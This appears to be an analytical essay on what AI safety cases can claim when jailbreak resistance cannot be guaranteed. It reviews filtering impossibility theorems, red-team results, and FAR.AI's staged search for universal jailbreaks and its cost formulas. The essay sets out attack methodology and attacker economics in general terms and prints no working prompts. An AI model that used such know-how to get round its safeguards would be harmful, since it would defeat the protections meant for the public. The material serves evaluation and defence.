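# What a safety case can claim when attack resistance cannot be guaranteed

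## Safety cases and why resistance to attack cannot be guaranteed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The practice developed in industries where one accident can kill many people, such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making, and has recently spread to artificial intelligence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) recounts that leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, now refer to safety cases in their safety policies. International research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities also refer to them.

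In the older industries, failures usually come from wear, weather, faulty design and human error. An AI model that answers questions from the public also faces users who deliberately try to make it fail. Developers try to stop them with safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or closing a user's account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards and obtains the help they are meant to block. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed model's safeguards will withstand every jailbreak, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. A safety case for such a model therefore has to rest on a weaker claim than that attacks will fail.

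### Claim, argument and evidence

Much of the later literature echoes a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the ministry's online safety guidance, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. This restriction matters for AI because a case built for a chatbot used by a few vetted laboratories does not carry over to the same model on a public website. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, requires a system to be "adequately safe", and no one in this tradition asks for absolute safety.

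A safety case is also larger than the document a developer publishes at launch, which is at best a summary of it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the safety case, which gathers all of a project's safety information into a set of arguments, from the report that summarises those arguments.

Practitioners commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard does so, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a worked example on the same principle. A claim is a statement that could turn out true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true, and test results without an argument are not a safety case.

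A chatbot may know enough chemistry and biology to help someone with weapons work. Its developer can train it to refuse such requests, ban accounts that keep trying, and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for roughly this arrangement, and a simplified version is enough to show the parts.

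The top claim is that the chatbot, with its safeguards on, does not add more than some threshold $T$ to the expected amount of large-scale harm. Behind the claim stands a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what skill and resources, and to what end. Here the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than 30,000 dollars. The argument then runs as follows. The chatbot can raise the risk only by helping such novices. To get useful help, a novice has to evade the refusals and the classifiers and keep an account open meanwhile. Few novices will spend that much effort. So the added harm stays below $T$. Each step needs support of its own:

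| Supporting claim | Evidence the developer could offer | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the refusals and classifiers takes a novice a long time | The hours a red team (people paid to break the safeguards) needed to get answers to a set of harmful requests | The red team had less skill, time or motivation than real attackers |
| The test requests resemble what a weapons-maker would ask | Review by specialists in the threat | The real path to harm runs through questions nobody thought to include |
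| A ban costs an attacker real time | A separate test of how hard it is to open new accounts | Fresh accounts are cheap |
| The public service has the same safeguards as the tested one | Configuration records and repeat tests after launch | An update quietly weakens a classifier |

Most of these rows depend on how clever and persistent an attacker is, which nobody can find out by inspecting the model.

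### Inability and mitigation

The developer in the example would find it far easier to argue that the chatbot cannot help with weapons, whatever anyone types into it. This is an inability claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case of this type. Its top claim is that the system lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries. This claim breaks down into a number of capability red lines, each with test evidence that the system has not crossed it. The advantage of an inability claim is that the developer does not have to address jailbreaks, since no prompt can extract knowledge a model does not have.

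A developer making a mitigation claim accepts that the model has a dangerous capability but argues that safeguards keep it from people who would misuse it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their "inability" cases rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, while their "red teamed" cases rely on attempts to break the mitigations. They say more research is needed to estimate overall risk from how difficult a capability is to access.

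Inability claims can also be wrong, because a test may understate what a model can do and better software around the model may raise its performance after the test. The larger problem is that models have become too capable for the claim to hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

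AI cyber capabilities have improved even faster. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, mock networks that a model has to break into without help. Over the period of the trends report, success rates were still low on the second and third of nine stages in one such range. In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder range, an enterprise network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched the cyber safeguards off, so the result does not measure what the public product can do. That is the right condition for testing an inability claim, though, and a claim based on the 2025 results would have held for only about a year.

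Clymer and colleagues rule out an inability case at the start because their assistant, without safeguards, gives meaningful uplift, which means an attacker can do more harm with the model than without it. That leaves only a mitigation claim. The two are easy to confuse in public statements. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that its Claude Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity, in contrast to Claude Mythos 5. The company bases this statement on the strength of its safeguards, so although it can read like an inability claim, it no longer holds if the safeguards fail.

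Shah and colleagues would consider it ideal to remove dangerous capabilities from a trained model, but they report that this has so far proved elusive and may also damage useful abilities. AISI sees early signs that leaving harmful material out of the training data can work, but does not yet know how precise this method is. A developer can hardly make a mitigation claim for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are published, because anyone can cheaply strip out the trained refusals and run the model without its monitors.

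### Chance failures and failures someone looks for

Engineers have good tools for failures that strike at random. Let $D$ stand for the mix of requests that ordinary users send, and call a request *bad* if the safeguarded model gives a harmful answer to it. The random failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,x \text{ is bad}\,].$$

If $D$ stays much the same from month to month, a tester can estimate $p$ from a sample, and $n$ requests will produce about $np$ failures. If one request in ten million causes a failure and the service handles ten million requests a day, the operator should expect about one failure a day and can decide whether that is tolerable.

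An attacker looks for any bad $x$ instead of drawing from $D$, and after finding one can send it again, adapt it or pass it on to others. From then on, the failure rate for that attacker is close to 1, while $p$, measured on ordinary traffic, has barely changed. Security depends on whether a bad input exists and how hard it is to find, and $p$ gives little information about either. A long run of tests without failures bounds the failure rate only for the mix of requests in those tests.

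Shah and colleagues also distinguish mistakes, where nobody is trying to cause the failure, from misuse. They expect standard engineering practice, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. For misuse, they warn that even if the developer's own testers cannot do harm with the model, an outsider who tries much harder may succeed. To compensate, they would give the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the mitigations or deliberately loosened thresholds.

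Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be judged by how it stands up to the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design, adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. They object that researchers usually test defences for language models against fixed lists of old attacks. Such a list is another $D$. A defence can score close to perfect on it, but the score only measures performance against attackers who never change their methods.

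The mix of attacks also changes over time. Clymer and colleagues expect the effectiveness of safeguards to shift after launch as the pool of adversaries grows, so the developer they describe keeps testing for as long as the model is available. Intuitions from ordinary engineering can also mislead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares layered safeguards to an aeroplane that can land safely on one engine. The comparison is sound advice to build several layers, but it is a less reliable guide to the odds that they all fail, because an attacker who defeats one layer, unlike a bird that wrecks one engine, may have studied the others.

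### What a guarantee looks like, and where it stops

Cryptographers prove statements about every adversary whose computing power is within a stated limit. Machine learning has proofs with a similar aim, and the best known concern image classifiers. An attacker can often fool these classifiers by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a steadier one, $g$, out of it. To classify an image $x$, the procedure adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, asks $f$ for its answer, repeats this many times, and takes the most frequent answer as $g(x)$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class under the noise, or a lower bound on it, and let $p_B$ be an upper bound on the probability of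 any other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image $x + \delta$ whose distance from $x$, $\|\delta\|_2$, is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. $R$ is the certified radius.

With two classes, an attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The only known fact about $f$ is that it gives class A on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the worst one splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. On the shifted cloud, it still gives class A with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A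 = 0.99$, this radius is about 1.16.

This guarantee assumes nothing about how $f$ works inside, and it covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented. In practice one has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty. The radius is also small. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand of them by 8 each. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier tuned to radius 0.5 and 44% for the one tuned to radius 3.0. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a radius larger than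 $R$ from the class probabilities alone.

This kind of certificate does not carry over to free text for several reasons, of which the size of the radius is the least important. Words are discrete, so there is no obvious way to add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence. A developer could define some other distance, such as the number of altered words, and certify within that, but closeness in wording is a poor guide to closeness in meaning. One changed word can turn an innocent request into a dangerous one, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Nasr and colleagues observe that small changes of wording can also shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Most importantly, the image attacker in the theorem has to keep the picture looking the same, but the person using the weapons chatbot does not have to stay near any starting text. They can type anything, at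 any length, over many turns, and care only about the answer.

### What the theory of filtering proves

If nobody can certify a model, a developer might instead try to prove things about a filter, a program that screens the model's requests or answers. Two groups of theorists have studied this approach and reached negative results, though these are easy to overstate.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge text by what it means or does rather than by the words it contains. Such a filter lets a string through if it belongs to a permitted set $P$ and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal. They start from Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Language models read and write programs, so by this theorem no filter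 on them can correctly sort every program into permitted and forbidden by what it does. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, since real inputs have limited length and real computers have limited memory, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the practical problem is also hard.

Their main theorem does not require unlimited machines. It assumes that answers have a maximum length, that the model can rewrite its answer under any reversible transformation the user specifies, and that the filter must treat a disguised forbidden text as forbidden whenever the reader can undo the disguise. If some forbidden strings are matched one-to-one with permitted strings, some reversible transformation performs that matching. Each of those permitted strings might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, and a filter that does not know what the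 user knows has to reject it, which contradicts its being permitted. The only permitted sets $P$ that avoid this contradiction are the empty set and the set of all strings, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

The theorem depends heavily on those assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models of the time did not always carry out such instructions accurately, although a model with a code interpreter might. The theorem concerns only answers and does not settle whether requests can be filtered. It also sets an all-or-nothing standard. A filter that catches most harmful answers but also blocks some harmless ones that it cannot read fails this standard, yet may still be well worth having. Glukhov and colleagues also observe that a user can sometimes assemble forbidden output from permissible parts. This problem is harder to dismiss because it affects any filter that looks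 at one exchange at a time.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their central tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a fixed, fairly large amount of computing to open. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that draw harmful answers from it, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Roughly, this is because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

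This theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved, and that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption as realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run and would itself need somebody to vouch for it. The theorem also establishes only that *some* such model exists, and they describe the one in their proof as contrived. They reply that odd-looking theoretical weaknesses have turned into real ones before, and cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which cost over 60 million dollars. Further theorems in the paper show how to defeat filters of any practical speed, but they require a model that shares a key with the attacker. Another covers filters on the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, but its measure of harm is constructed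 in the proof and no party can consult it directly.

A developer can no longer hope for a general theorem that a good enough external filter makes any model safe, but neither paper, taken literally, shows that any particular filter now in use is inadequate. The results of Ball and colleagues apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. They do not cover monitors that read a model's internal activity, which Shah and colleagues list among their mitigations, though nobody has proved that those monitors make a model safe either.

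### The record of adaptive attacks

Without proof that a system resists attack, the evidence comes from people who try to break it, and in 2025 and 2026 they mostly succeeded. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition that exposed critical vulnerabilities in leading AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in prompt injection, in which attackers place text in material a model reads, such as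 a web page, to make it follow their instructions. All 13 frontier models were vulnerable, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Even the most elaborately protected products have been jailbroken. By late 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and broke two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under 300 dollars each.

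These figures measure different things and should not be compared directly. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were research proposals tested one at a time, whereas commercial services use several layers of defence. The 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt injection contest covers all attempts by 464 participants of varying skill. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, 139 of them would give better than even odds of at least one success. Attempts are not independent, because good attackers learn from failures and poor ones may repeat them, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

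The same sources also report improvements. AISI compared two systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier one and more than 7 hours for the later one. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than 14,000 dollars, but stressed that this did not certify the models as safe. These gains came from deliberate work on safeguards. More capable models are not automatically more robust, as AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its robustness to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$).

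Nasr and colleagues note that many everyday security mechanisms also stay secure only because breaking them would take more computation than present technology can deliver. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day, and the safeguards in these tests often took less computation than that to break. A developer therefore cannot be as confident in these safeguards as a cryptographer is in encryption. But a safety case can still use a hundredfold difference between models in the effort needed to break them. It can also use ordinary computer security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring, which Glukhov and colleagues recommend when perfect filtering is impossible.

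That leaves four claims a developer can make in place of a guarantee. The first is that defeating the safeguards takes more time, money or skill than the attackers in the threat model will devote to it. The second is that even a successful attack gives the attacker little they could use. The third is that the developer will detect misuse through monitoring and stop it before serious harm follows. The fourth is that limits outside the model bound the damage even if an attacker has completely compromised the model.

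## Measuring what it costs to break a safeguard

A developer who claims that an attack costs too much has to measure that cost. Most published jailbreak results instead give a pass rate, the share of test attacks that the safeguards stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, some disguised with common adversarial techniques, with how often it answers harmless ones. Pass rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but even a perfect one supports only a weak claim about an attacker who can keep trying.

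### What ten thousand clean tests allow

Suppose a tester sends $N$ independent attacks and every one fails. If each attack really has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which for small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.03%.

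If 10,000 clean tests only show that the success rate is below 0.03% per attempt, an attacker who also makes 10,000 independent attempts could still have a $1-(1-0.0003)^{10000}$, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. The 0.03% bound comes from the same calculation in reverse, so for any $N$, a clean test of $N$ attempts cannot rule out that an attacker with $N$ attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through. To hold an attacker with 10,000 attempts to a 1% chance, the developer would need a success rate of about one in a million per attempt, and about three million clean tests to establish it.

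Real attempts are not independent, and the November 2026 contest in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an idea of how far off the assumption is. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. Overall, 2.8% of the messages broke a model, with rates ranging from 0.3% for the most robust of the 24 models to 11.4% for the least. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent 1,260 would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants did, about a quarter. Some of the others may have stopped after a few messages, but differences in skill probably matter too. A rate per attempt averages over people who never succeed and people who succeed repeatedly, and a safety case has to address the second group.

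Pass rates can also conflict with other test results. GPT-5.6 Sol has a pass rate of 59%, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI reports the 59% while describing how it trained the model, so the figure may not include the effect of the classifiers around it. The figure also measures individual refusals, whereas FAR.AI looked for techniques that work reliably across many requests.

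A cost figure needs a date, because a score can go out of date even without a new model release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts. Most models gave stable results between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

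A cost claim is about how much an attacker has to spend before an attack works. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* is the most explicit attempt to put a price on this. FAR.AI's red team collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. That is too many to test, so the team took two samples. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Both samples covered the main types of attack about evenly, which kept the expert from just refining one favourite.

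The candidates had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were simpler ones with an obviously harmful purpose. Trying all 1,500 candidates on every request would have taken over two million attempts for four models. FAR.AI therefore screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

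1. Each candidate attacks 8 requests and goes forward if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. The survivors attack 24 new requests and have to succeed on at least half.
3. Those still left attack all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI calls a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of them, which means 54.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain (6.3% of candidates) and 18 that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%). The expert's smaller sample yielded 385 for Grok 4.5 (77%) and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (46%). Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

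The expert does not seem to have found new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of the expert and random search were closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random search seems to be a good way to find where a model is weak, but it does poorly at estimating how easily a skilled person can exploit it.

These counts depend on how success is judged. FAR.AI used three automated graders, which scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted an attack as successful only if all three agreed. To check the graders, its staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks, but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology.

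FAR.AI argues that these misses do not change the comparison between models, which seems right for the overall ranking. They may matter more for the 75% threshold. If a jailbreak obtained harmful answers to all 72 biology requests and the graders missed a third of them, they would credit it with 48 successes, short of the 54 it needs. Misses are probably not spread so evenly, because a full and clear answer should be easier to recognise than a borderline one. Still, FAR.AI's finding of no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks. Grader error is a less likely explanation for the clean results of the Anthropic and OpenAI models. When staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no real jailbreaks.

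### From a count to a price

FAR.AI's headline prices are plain averages. It divided what it spent on each model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may be 63 versions of the same idea. An appendix to the technical report therefore estimates what a thrifty attacker would spend to find one. This attacker works through the candidates in random order, screens each one cheaply, and confirms only those that look promising:

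$$C = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets a screen of $K_1 = 8$ attempts, and the share $\bar{s}$ that pass the screen go on to a longer test of $K = 103$ attempts, which includes the first 8. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of attempts an attacker needs to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. The third factor is the average number of candidates the attacker tests before one succeeds, where $|V|$ is the size of the pool and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both the screen and the longer test.

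In an example with invented numbers, an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and the $w_v$ of 1,000 candidates add up to 20. The attacker then makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about 64 dollars.

The last factor corrects for duplicates. FAR.AI measures the similarity of two candidate jailbreaks by the share of techniques they have in common. For $m$ equally good jailbreaks with an average overlap of $\rho$, the factor is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. It is 1 for ten unrelated jailbreaks and 10 for ten identical ones, which together count as one. A factor of 3 would raise the price in the invented example from 64 to about 191 dollars.

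This correction is debatable, because an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool would find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. The correction makes more sense for attackers who have their own pool, which may not include the one idea that works.

The appendix also prices a less clever attacker, who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test. The estimates, in US dollars, are:

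| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 102 | 719 | 307 | 3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 136 | 838 | 393 | 2,800 |
| Explosives | 164 | 925 | 316 | 1,900 |
| Cyber | 206 | 954 | 581 | 6,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a plain average of 24 dollars for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The same experiment on the same model thus gives 24, 206 or 954 dollars, depending on how the cost is calculated. The technical report does not support the announcement's claim that 58 dollars is enough for an attack that works in every domain tested. The report counts a jailbreak that works in any one of the five domains, and it reports finding none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

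The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried. A developer can therefore use such figures to argue that one model is much harder to break than another by this method, but not that an attacker would have to pay any particular sum.

When FAR.AI found no candidate that worked, the $w_v$ add up to almost zero and the price goes to infinity, so FAR.AI replaces the sum with $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. By the rule of three, if all $|V|$ candidates fail, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in $|V|$ would work, so an attacker has to try at least $|V|/3$ of them on average. This gives a price of "more than 14,200 dollars". The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two weaker models in biology, because it depends on how much FAR.AI searched. A larger search that also found nothing would have raised it.

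FAR.AI interprets this as 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least that much. This claim is too strong because the figure is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will be lucky. In a random search with an average cost of $C$, the chance of success within a budget $B$ is roughly $1 - e^{-B/C}$. If the true average were exactly 14,200 dollars, about one attacker in ten would succeed for 1,500 dollars or less, and about half would succeed for less than 10,000.

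The threat model of Clymer and colleagues has a novice with up to $30,000. If the novice had FAR.AI's tools and spent the full amount on the search, the chance of success would be 88%. To bring that chance down to 5%, FAR.AI would have had to search about 40 times as much and still find nothing. Finding nothing in a search of this size therefore does not yet support the claim that such an attacker will fail, although the true cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 may be far higher than these figures imply.

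FAR.AI is more cautious about its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets this standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the types tested can reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The defences needed to meet it are all publicly described and already used in other companies' products. FAR.AI stresses that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it can be broken in ways that better engineering would have prevented. In a safety case, the standard is therefore mainly useful for refuting a claim that attacks require substantial resources, which is hard to defend if the model fails. A developer whose model passes still has to show what a more determined attacker would need.

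### Counting hours instead

Anthropic has mostly reported how many hours attackers spent. It tested its first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company let the public attack an improved version for a week. In about 3,700 hours, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 the company reported over 1,700 hours of red-teaming for the next generation of classifiers. For Claude Fable 5, in June, it reported a bounty programme of over 1,000 hours that again produced no universal jailbreak.

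The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If discoveries came at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would support the claim that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. Ten people could work 330 hours in a week. The steady rate is also a generous assumption, because hours from different people are not interchangeable. The 183 participants in the first programme averaged about 16 hours each, so their results give little idea of what one of them could do in 3,000 hours. Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within a brief first testing window.

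AISI times its experts until they succeed, so its figures show how long successful attacks actually took. It compared a system that took 10 minutes to break with one that took over 7 hours. The expert broke the first by finding and applying a flaw that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly measure the time needed to reuse somebody else's discovery, while the 7 hours measure the time needed to develop a new attack.

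Both times are for biological misuse, one of the best defended areas, and do not apply to other areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher reported that the team took about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other kinds of harm. A safety case that covers several kinds of misuse needs a separate figure for each.

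In a more recent test of cyber misuse, AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which probably describes the same work, reports that the jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied.

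Hours and dollars are hard to convert into each other, partly because testers stop timing at different levels of success. FAR.AI stops when a technique works on 75% of the requests in one domain. Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak is stricter, requiring that the user can use the model as if it had no safeguards. A developer and an attacker may also disagree about whether a particular attack succeeded. Soon after Fable 5 was released, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest was public information.

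### What the MLCommons benchmark measures

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the plain prompts minus the share under attack. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does not try to measure the resources an attack requires.

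The gap helps separate two properties that a single safety score combines, because a model may reliably refuse plain requests but answer them when they are disguised. But it averages over eleven attacks, while a real attacker would pick the best one, and it leaves out how long anyone had to search. Three of the larger systems had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. A safety case could cite a small gap as evidence that known single-message attacks do little to raise the rate of unsafe answers, provided that rate was low to begin with.

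### Paying once and using it many times

The costs so far cover only finding a jailbreak. If finding one costs $D$ and using it costs $r$, then $n$ people who share it pay an average of $D/n + r$. With a discovery cost of 14,200 dollars, a reuse cost of 5 dollars and 1,000 users, the average is 19.20 dollars. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum pays only the 5 dollars.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

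Developers who host their own models can argue that a published jailbreak does not work for long. FAR.AI expects word-for-word copies of public prompts to be less effective because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so it rebuilt most of its techniques from the underlying ideas. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier periods to keep them from working again. Developers of open-weight models cannot patch the copies that other people already run.

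When the developer patches jailbreaks, what matters is how much work it takes to keep a working one for as long as the attacker needs it. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours of expert work and a harmful project takes six months. If the developer notices and closes each jailbreak within a week, the attacker needs about 26 of them, or 182 hours of work. If the developer never notices, the attacker needs only one, or 7 hours. A claim about the attacker's effort therefore depends on how well the developer detects jailbreaks. Anthropic also relies on detection for Fable 5. It says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

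A single number cannot represent all this. Clymer and colleagues use a safeguard evasion curve, which relates an attacker's effort to the number of harmful requests the model answers. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating for jailbreaks that includes how easy they are to deploy.

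### Testers and attackers with different tools

FAR.AI acknowledges that its prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit. They cover the fees for using the model, but not the work of collecting and adapting 67 techniques, the red-teamer's experience, or the graders that checked whether an answer was any good. A novice without these would pay much more than 58 dollars, or would need help. The formula also does not include the possibility that the developer closes the attacker's account halfway through the search.

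Developers can fairly argue that such tests overstate the danger from novices. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its expert's 7 hours, but none of these tests timed novices. A developer who relies on this difference should recruit people who match the threat model, give them a realistic budget, and time them.

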